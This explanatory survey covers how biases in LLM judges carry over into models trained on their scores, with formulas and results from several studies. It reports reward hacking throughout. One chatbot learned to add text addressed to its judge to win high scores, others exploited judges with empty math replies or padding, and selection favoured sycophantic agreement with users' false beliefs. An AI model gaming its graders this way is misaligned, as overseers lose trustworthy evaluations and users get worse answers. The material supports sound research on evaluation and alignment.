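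Random error mainly slows learning. Position bias does the same if the developer shuffles the order of the answers. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30 per cent of comparisons regardless of content, and picks the better answer in the rest. With shuffled order, the better answer wins 70 per cent of the time on merit and another 15 per cent by chance. The judge's choices still favour the better answer, but less consistently than they would without the bias. But if the longer answer always came first, the same judge would train the model to write longer answers.

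*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) groups twelve judge biases by where the misleading cue lies. For nine of them, the cue is in the answer itself: length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, flattery, emotion, needless detail, and signs of the author's gender or race. A model can learn to put more of any of these in its answers. The other three are the order of the answers, a statement that most people prefer one of them, and a tendency to read the later answer as a second thought. These are normally outside the model's control because the developer sets up the comparison.

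Zhou and colleagues count a judge's failure to notice faulty reasoning as an error rather than a bias, because it comes from limited ability. In training, such a failure can still push a model toward a particular mistake. Suppose some programs wrongly treat every fourth year as a leap year. If the judge overlooks the mistake, it gives correct and incorrect programs the same score, and training does not discourage the incorrect ones. If the judge uses the same wrong rule, it will give correct programs lower scores, and the model will learn the mistake.

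### How large the shift is

A model that did nothing but maximise reward would end up giving only its highest-scoring answers. Developers often prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities separate. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the model that does best under this objective:

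probability after = probability before × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Now suppose the judge adds a bonus b to every answer with some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a favourite word. Take two equally good answers, one with the word and one without. Dividing one equation by the other cancels Z and the reward they have in common, which leaves only the bonus. The ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of exp(b ÷ β). The factor is the same for every such pair, so it holds for the feature as a whole:

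odds after = odds before × exp(b ÷ β)

The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the word appear in 5 per cent of answers and let b ÷ β be 0.3. The odds start at 5 ÷ 95 = 0.0526. Since exp(0.3) is 1.35, they rise to 0.0710, which is a share of 6.6 per cent. Few readers would notice the change. Larger bonuses, or a weaker penalty, have much larger effects:

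| b ÷ β | Feature starts in 0.1% of answers | Starts in 5% | Starts in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 6.6% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 12.5% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 51.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 88.7% | 99.3% |

The formula assumes that training runs until the model reaches the best point under the objective. Most runs stop earlier, so the table shows the eventual result of training, not how quickly a run approaches it. The formula also assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer with the feature, and that the starting model already produces the feature sometimes, because multiplying zero odds by anything leaves zero. Finally, it assumes there is a penalty, but several of the studies below set β to zero, in which case only the length and settings of the run limit how far the model moves.

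GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a bonus for the favoured word can have the same effect whatever its size. Suppose eight answers are equally good and two of them contain the word. Each of the two ends up 1.62 standard deviations above the average, whether the bonus is 0.3 points or 1 point. The size of the bonus matters only when the answers also differ in quality, because its effect then depends on how large it is relative to those differences.

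Real features are seldom unrelated to quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) It follows from their result that the odds grow by this factor:

average of exp(reward ÷ β) with the feature ÷ average of exp(reward ÷ β) without it

Both averages are over the starting model's answers. The exponential gives very high scores heavy weight, so a feature can spread even when it lowers the average score. Suppose that, in units of β, answers without the feature all score 0.5, while nine-tenths of those with it score 0 and one-tenth score 3. Answers with the feature average only 0.3, but the factor is 2.91 ÷ 1.65 = 1.76, so the feature becomes more common. With a penalty ten times as strong, the factor is 0.98 and the feature becomes slightly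 rarer. A developer who tests a judge by its average scores, or in a training run with a strong penalty, could miss a bias that appears when the penalty is weaker.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They collected questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more candidates made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. The result supports the predicted direction of the effect, although the researchers only selected replies and did not train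 a model on them.

The developer can correct for this by subtracting β times the logarithm of that factor from the score of every answer with the feature, which returns the feature to its original share. In the simple case, the amount to subtract is b. But the correction requires a reliable detector for the feature, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes instead.

### Format bias, from labels to the trained model

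An early set of experiments, reported in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), followed a preference from labels to reward model to chatbot. The researchers first took formatted answers and made copies without the formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of pairs, the version with emojis in 86.75 per cent and the version with a list in 75.75 per cent. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time.

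They then removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and added back a small number in which the formatted answer always won. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

| Labels added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% favouring the format | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
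| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70 per cent is at most about 500 examples. So few were enough partly because, after the filtering, the reward model could learn about bold text and lists only from these examples. In an ordinary set, many other pairs would contain lists, in both winning and losing responses, and 500 one-sided examples would probably have less effect.

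In the last step, the researchers used these reward models to train chatbots. They had Llama 3 8B write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and trained it with DPO on the best and worst of the five. All four trained models used more bold text and lists than the original, and the reward model with extra bold examples increased bold text the most. Even the reward model trained on the filtered labels increased both formats, so removing the formatted examples had not made it neutral.

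The bias grew stronger when the model kept writing new answers during training. DPO on one batch of 20,000 prompts gave about the same bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further batches increased it. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that also scores fresh answers, produced more bias than ordinary DPO. The PPO runs started with the penalty β at 0.01. If they had reached the optimum under that penalty, a bonus of only 0.03 would have raised a feature's frequency from 5 to 51 per cent of answers.

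Deleting biased labels removed 57 per cent of the preference pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one to capture the effect of formatting. Its preference for lists and bold text fell from about 90 per cent to between 50 and 57 per cent, with little loss of accuracy.

### When the judge's score rises and quality does not

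When a model scores higher after training, either its answers have improved or it has learned to produce something the judge overvalues. Researchers call the second case reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires a measure of quality that the training did not use.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of the bonus in the derivation. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked whether the answer had a chosen feature. The reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The four features were particular words, a warm phrase of good wishes, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B in eight runs, one for each feature on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions.

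In six of the eight, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never adopted the feature, and the researchers suspect it was too rare in those answers for the model to encounter it. This fits the first column of the table of odds, where a very rare feature stays rare unless the bonus is large.

To isolate the effect of the bias, the researchers also trained the model without any bonus. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. On both tests, training with the bonus left the model worse than before training. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers, some of the affected models hardly declined. Wang and colleagues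 suggest that the judge in that test favored the same habits.

How soon the model took up a feature depended largely on whether the feature was already more common in good answers. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than bad ones during the first 60 training steps.

| Task and favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
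| Medical, good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A habit that good answers share becomes more common as the model improves, so the bonus then applies to many answers. With only six runs, this pattern is only suggestive. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how quickly a feature spread once it had begun to. In one case, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring answers at every bonus setting. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

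A judge's preference can enter the model it trains even if nobody adds a bonus for it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B was trained to answer medical and science questions with scores from judges that had only their natural faults. One judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) and one was strong (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

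With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong judge. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions.

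Even training with the strong judge made answers worse by another measure. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without one. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. In this case the preference for length came from the rubric, and the judge passed it on by applying the rubric accurately. However, the panel may have its own preferences, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. They also cite earlier work in which models improved substantially when trained on rewards that had little to do with correctness, so a change after training does not by itself show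 what the model learned from the judge.

A third study found that a panel of other models is not fully independent either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train chatbots. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

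Most chatbots trained by judges that scored answers immediately eventually received the top mark of 9 from their own judge, while their score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. Before it was used for training, the largest of these judges had agreed closely with GPT-OSS-120B, scoring 87.8 where 100 is perfect agreement. This agreement was measured on answers by other models, written before any model had started learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

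With the reasoning judges, the chatbots' scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose as well, which seemed to solve the problem. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one chatbot, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, was no longer doing what users asked. It had learned to add text addressed to the judge, which earned it high scores from the small judge, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, the chatbot scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

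These judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. Chatbots trained with other reasoning judges, which had not been trained on that reasoning, fooled only their own judge. Copying the larger model's reasoning may also have copied its weakness, so that whatever fooled the small judge fooled the large one. A rising score from a second model did not guarantee quality.

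### Which flaw a model finds

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a single run usually brings out one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer could predict which. Their judges compared a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and sometimes accepted replies with no solution in them at all. The researchers measured how often the starting model wrote each kind of empty reply and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two:

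exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × share of these the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a kind of reply that makes up 2 per cent of answers and gets past the judge 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1, which is the average number of such replies that get past the judge in each step. A kind that makes up 0.5 per cent of answers and gets past the judge 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The model should learn the first kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

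The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted that flaw in only 6 of these runs, and the model's habits alone in only 2. Later in some runs, the model shifted to a different kind of reply that the judge accepted more often. The starting model's habits helped determine which flaw the model exploited first, while the judge's preferences had more influence on the kind of reply it ended up giving.

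Only hard problems led to exploitation. When a model rarely solves a problem, an undeserved reward may be the only reward in its group of eight replies, and GRPO then scores that reply 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. On an easy problem, where six of the eight replies succeed, a rewarded reply scores only about 0.5 standard deviations above average.

The model being trained, Qwen2.5 1.5B, almost never wrote these empty replies by itself, so the researchers first added some to its fine-tuning data. Three runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A judge's flaw can stay harmless as long as the model being trained never produces replies that exploit it, so a judge that is safe for training one model may be unsafe for another.

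### Whether a student copies its grader's mistakes

A model can also outperform whatever graded it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model still closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The training pushed the strong model to reproduce the weak one's labels, including the mistakes, but the strong model did not simply imitate them. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization.

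Goel and colleagues approach the effect by looking at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. They ask how a student that is right 60 per cent of the time could reach 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent of questions, so at least one is right on the other 88 per cent. If the student is right only where its supervisor is also right, that figure falls to 70 per cent, and combining them cannot improve on the supervisor. A supervisor from the student's own family that makes similar mistakes would therefore leave less room for correction.

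Whether a grader's mistakes are random or systematic also affects what its student learns. If a grader mislabels 20 per cent of examples at random, most labels for any kind of question are still right, and a student that learns the general pattern can do better than its grader. If the grader is instead always wrong about one kind of question that makes up 20 per cent of the total, the wrong labels also form a pattern. A student that learns all the labels perfectly will be right 80 per cent of the time, like its grader, and can do better only if something stops it from learning the wrong pattern.

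Theoretical work has identified several things that might let a student model do better than its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple statistical models that a student can beat a teacher that has fitted its own data too closely, if the student's training keeps it from fitting every detail. A student can also learn the easy part of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for the parts the teacher cannot learn. Other accounts depend on stopping the training before the student learns the teacher's errors. These accounts describe what can happen in simplified settings, and none implies that a student will correct a consistent preference it can readily learn.

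Evidence from language-model judges suggests that models trained on a judge's verdicts often learn its biases too. Small judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts came to prefer GPT-4's flawed answers even as their general agreement with people improved. Format preferences are even easier to learn, because a list or a bold heading is a simpler pattern than correctness. One open reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred bold text in 95.5 per cent of pairs but exclamation marks in only 28.5 per cent. Its training labels also favoured bold text and disfavoured exclamation marks.

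Reinforcement learning also gives a student less chance to correct its grader's mistakes than the weak-to-strong experiments did. In those experiments, the student learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, so a rare mistake stayed rare. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, and each undeserved reward makes it write more like the one rewarded. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the model will learn. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9 per cent accurate on ordinary answers with the less specialised model it came from, which was 93.3 per cent accurate. On hard problems, the model in training learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two kinds of empty reply more than 60 per cent of the time, while the other accepted them 13 and 37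 per cent of the time.

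## When a bias grows, holds or fades over repeated rounds

Suppose a judge favours answers that contain a certain word, and a developer trains a model on that judge's grades for ten rounds. The bias grows if the share of answers containing the word keeps rising each round. It holds if the share rises at first and then levels off, and it fades if the share falls back towards where it started.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases "compound across generations" and cites studies in which newer models are more biased than older ones. But newer models also differ in size, data and training method, so this trend is not enough to show that repeated training increased the bias. Researchers could test this by measuring the bias in the same way after every round, repeating the runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and running a parallel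 series with an unbiased judge. Without the parallel series, they could not rule out that a feature the judge favors spread because it makes answers better.

A judge's bias can stay the same while the feature the judge favours becomes more common in the models trained on its grades. The bias can change only if the judge changes, for instance when the newly trained model takes over the grading.

### The same bonus over many rounds

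In one round of training, a judge's bonus b multiplies the odds of a favoured feature by exp(b ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the next round starts from the newly trained model, and the penalty now measures distance from that model, the odds grow by the same factor again:

odds after n rounds = original odds × exp(n × b ÷ β)

In the earlier invented example, where b ÷ β is 0.3 and the favoured word starts in 5 per cent of answers, one round raises its share to 6.6 per cent, five rounds to about 19 per cent and ten rounds to about 51 per cent. Ten such rounds have the same effect as a single round with a penalty one-tenth as strong, so resetting the penalty's reference point each round gradually weakens the penalty.

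If the penalty always measures distance from the original model, every round has the same optimum, so the share moves once to 6.6 per cent and stays there.

Adding new human writing gives a result between these two. Suppose the developer trains each round's starting model on a mixture of the last model's answers and new human writing, and the word still appears 5 per cent of the time in the human writing. If the model learns to use the word as often as it appears in the mixture, the human writing lowers the word's share between rounds.

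Replacing the judge with the newly trained model can change the bonus. A model that uses the word more may also reward it more when it grades. The last two rows of the table show what happens if each new judge's bonus is a fifth larger or a fifth smaller than the previous judge's.

| How the rounds are linked | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each starts from the last model | 6.6% | 19.1% | 51.4% | 95.5% |
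| Each is tied to the original model | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Last model, with one-fifth outside text | 6.6% | 13.6% | 22.3% | 33.8% |
| Last model, with half outside text | 6.6% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Last model, new judge with a larger bonus each time | 6.6% | 32.9% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Last model, new judge with a smaller bonus each time | 6.6% | 12.6% | 16.7% | 18.8% |

With one-fifth outside text, the share levels off just below 40 per cent. So outside text limits the growth but doesn't necessarily keep the bias small, and it helps less if other models with the same habit wrote some of it. Like the one-round formula, the table assumes that each round runs until the model reaches its best point.

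### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The most direct test of a biased judge over more than one round builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and examined when it works. The researchers give a "teacher" model instructions saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instructions, on the remaining lists. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

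One explanation is that the two models start with the same parameters. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output, even if it is only numbers, then tends to move the student's parameters toward the teacher's. Much of the effect seems to depend on a few places in the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues identified the rare points where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving those points out of the training mostly removed the transfer.

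Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers asked the same questions without the standard instructions used in training, the rank-32 model named the wolf in only 12.9 per cent of its answers. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters produced no effect.

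Researchers disagree about how closely related the teacher and student must be for transfer to occur. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different parameters, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in starting parameters, size, design and training text.

### A biased judge over two rounds

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, gave the love of animals to a judge instead of a teacher. The judge and the student were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no assigned preference, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's instructions told it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers did not ask it for a verdict. They calculated how probable it found each list with those instructions and with neutral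 ones, and took the difference:

preference score = log P(list | animal-loving instructions) − log P(list | neutral instructions)

The researchers treated the list with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They fine-tuned one copy of the student on the preferred lists and another on the rejected lists. In a separate version of the experiment, they used DPO, training one copy with the labels as given and the other with the labels reversed. They trained a control copy on lists chosen without reference to an animal. All the copies then answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. For the second round, each copy wrote new lists for the judge to score, and the researchers trained that copy again in the same direction.

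The table shows how far each copy's preference for the animal moved from the control's. The total effect is the gap between the two copies. The paper does not state the unit.

| Method and animal | Trained towards the judge's choice, rounds 1 and 2 | Trained away from it, rounds 1 and 2 | Total effect, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, cat | +0.90, +0.89 | −0.32, −1.03 | 1.22, 1.92 |
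| Fine-tuning, lion | +1.98, +2.56 | −0.28, −1.15 | 2.26, 3.72 |
| Fine-tuning, panda | +1.04, +1.45 | −0.31, −0.45 | 1.35, 1.92 |
| DPO, cat | +5.47, +5.94 | −7.87, −2.30 | 13.34, 8.24 |
| DPO, lion | +9.51, +5.46 | −3.73, −4.12 | 13.24, 9.58 |
| DPO, panda | +0.29, −0.19 | −1.07, −0.37 | 1.36, 0.18 |

Over repeated rounds, the total effect grew for all three animals with fine-tuning and shrank for all three with DPO. The paper's abstract mentions only that the traits strengthen, while the weaker effect with DPO appears in the appendix.

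A real developer would train only towards the judge's choice, and the results in that direction are less consistent. With fine-tuning, the preference grew for lions and pandas but not for cats. The larger total for cats came entirely from the copy trained on rejected lists. With DPO, the preference for cats rose slightly while the other two fell. Magistrali and colleagues also measured the share of questions on which the copy trained on preferred lists favoured the animal more than the other copy did. Between rounds of fine-tuning, this share went from 70 to 68 per cent for cats and stayed at 96 per cent for lions and 84 per cent for pandas.

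The paper gives one value for each shift and doesn't report how much it varies between training runs, so some of the smaller changes may be chance. Two rounds are also too few to tell steady growth from a rise that is about to stop. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a bias that rose quickly in early iterations of training and much less in later ones. By then, both answers in many pairs already showed the bias, so the labels for those pairs could no longer favour it.

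Most developers use judges that give their verdicts in text, and Magistrali and colleagues tested such a judge in one round of DPO. The judge read two lists and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". If the bias had passed to the student, the copy trained towards the judge's choices should have favoured the animal more than the other copy did on well over half of the questions. It did so on only 0 per cent for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas, so the effect was reversed. With a judge fine-tuned to love the animal, the figure was 58 to 84 per cent for lions and pandas, but at most 2 per cent for cats.

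The test also differs from ordinary grading because the subtraction in the preference score removes nearly every influence on the judge's choices except the animal. Kim and Choi (2026) kept those other influences in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen models to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The reward for each list was the full log-probability assigned by a judge biased toward one animal. They ran the training in pairs that differed only in the judge's favored animal, and compared the two students after 80 steps.

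Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. Kim and Choi describe one that changes the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. The animal the student named changed in only two combinations. No combination showed a clear shift when the judge came from the other model family. When the researchers removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the judge's preference caused it.

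This was a single run with one judge, so it does not show what further rounds would do, but it casts doubt on the assumption of a constant bonus. As the student changed during training, so did the lists that would move it towards the animal. In some runs, the judge's scores began to favour those lists only after training had started, and in others the scores began to disfavour them. A hidden preference of this kind could therefore grow in one round and shrink in the next. A preference for bold text should be steadier, because a judge can recognise bold text however much the student has changed.

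### Models that grade themselves

When a model judges its own work, any improvement or fault in its grading affects the next round. An early study of this loop, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), used self-refinement, which involves no training. The model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it, keeping the new version only if it gives that version a higher score. Models refined translations from Yoruba into English ten times. The study defined self-bias as the model's score minus a human score, both on a scale from −25 to 0. Over the ten steps, self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. One graduate student supplied the human scores, for 50 translations from the start and 50 from the end, and found no measurable improvement in quality.

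The gap grew because the procedure kept whatever the model overrated. The models' judgement did not become more biased, since their parameters never changed. Part of this growth would occur even if the judge's errors were purely random, because a rule that keeps only higher-scoring versions also favours those that scored too high by chance. The same is true of part of the increase the study found when Llama 2 7B chose the best of several translations it had written. Its self-bias was 8.75 points with one candidate and 20.9 with 32.

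Random error is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers also had each model paraphrase translations by another system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models rated them as improvements. Accurate feedback from an outside program with access to a reference translation reduced the self-bias and led to real gains in quality.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on answers it had written and graded itself. They started with M1, a version of Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on examples of good answers and good grading. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and used DPO to train M2 from M1. M2 then wrote and graded the data for M3. The table includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key.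 The paper gives no unit for length.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The models became slightly better judges as well as more successful chatbots, so a judge that learns from its own verdicts does not necessarily get worse. But their answers also became 42 per cent longer in one round and another 64 per cent longer in the next. GPT-4 decided the win rates, and judges often favour long answers, so length may have contributed to the higher win rates, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models' answers, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

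The growth in length is consistent with a bias that grows when each round starts from the previous round's model. It is weak evidence of such a bias, because the study did not measure each judge's preference for length or repeat the rounds with a judge that ignored length. Longer answers may have won partly because they were better.

Later work examines the loop more closely. In the training procedure that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the one-round formula gives:

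new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives one of them 60 per cent of the time, and β is 1. Each round then squares the odds, so the share of the more common answer rises from 60 per cent to 69, then 84, then 96. The effective bonus grows each time because the judge becomes more confident along with the model. Three rounds nearly eliminate the less common answer, whether it is right or wrong. A habit that starts in a minority of answers fades for the same reason.

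*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports a similar problem in experiments where models supplied their own rewards in reinforcement learning. Errors in the rewards accumulated during training, and a growing share of them were rewards for wrong answers. These did more harm than failures to reward right answers, which mainly slow learning.

### Training on a predecessor's answers

Traits can also pass down a series of models without a judge. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each successor on the previous model's output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if any model from the fourth successor onwards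 scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait.

With supervised fine-tuning, each successor started from the original model and learned only from its predecessor's answers. Most traits held or faded. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive tone lasted 20 cycles without becoming stronger. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

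The few cases of growth were fragile. In one, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers created the trait with 24 examples, but nearly vanished within six cycles when they used 26. When they repeated the growing case ten times from the same first model, changing only the later random choices, the trait never grew again. Growing traits also tended to ruin the answers, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

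DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always labelled the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to represent users who like whatever the current model does. When each cycle continued from the last model, traits grew across a wide range of settings and the answers remained fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The first two rows of the calculation show the same contrast.

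A judge that prefers its own answers, and is replaced after each round by the newest model, would push later models in a similar direction. The push would be much weaker, because real judges choose their own worse answers only somewhat more often than they choose other models' worse answers. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to training at the largest laboratories.

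Research on how languages change helps to explain why a trait may grow in one series and fade in another. In iterated learning, each learner teaches the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) explains that in a chain of ideal statistical learners, later ones are eventually "taught nothing they don't already know". What they pass on comes to reflect their prior, or what they were inclined to believe before any lessons.

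In an invented example, every learner begins with a 60 per cent inclination towards habit A and 40 per cent towards habit B. Each sees one example of its teacher's behaviour, which points to the teacher's actual habit 80 per cent of the time, adopts a habit with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it, and then teaches the next learner. If the first teacher has habit B, the chance of habit A is 39 per cent for the first learner, 53 for the second and 57 for the third, and it settles at 60. If the first teacher has habit A, the chance falls from 100 per cent to 74, then 65, then 62, and also settles at 60. Habit A grows or fades depending on whether it starts below or above the learners' own inclination.

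*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten simple neural networks. The networks learned words like "at least three", which stay true when more things are added, slightly more easily than words like "exactly three". The words started with random meanings, but later generations mostly produced the easier kind. Ren and colleagues applied the theory to language models in 2024 and found that repeated learning gradually amplified subtle biases, according to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025).

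If these accounts hold for models trained on one another's text, a bias that the whole model family shares could return even after a developer removes it from one generation. A trait that a judge has imposed against the models' usual tendency should fade once that judge is no longer used.

### Model collapse and filtering by a verifier

Repeated training can also make models worse for reasons unrelated to a judge's preferences. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model learns from the previous one's output, the series gradually loses information about the original human data, which they called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies this loss as the main cause. Rare material is the easiest to lose. If a turn of phrase appears in 1 per cent of a model's answers and its successor learns from 100 of them, there is a 37 per cent chance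 that none contains the phrase, and a successor that has never been trained on it is unlikely to pass it on.

Chance losses of this kind can erase a bias as easily as something rare and useful, so model collapse is not evidence that judges' biases grow, although both problems arise when models learn from models. Such losses may partly explain why the traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments lasted longer when each model learned from more examples.

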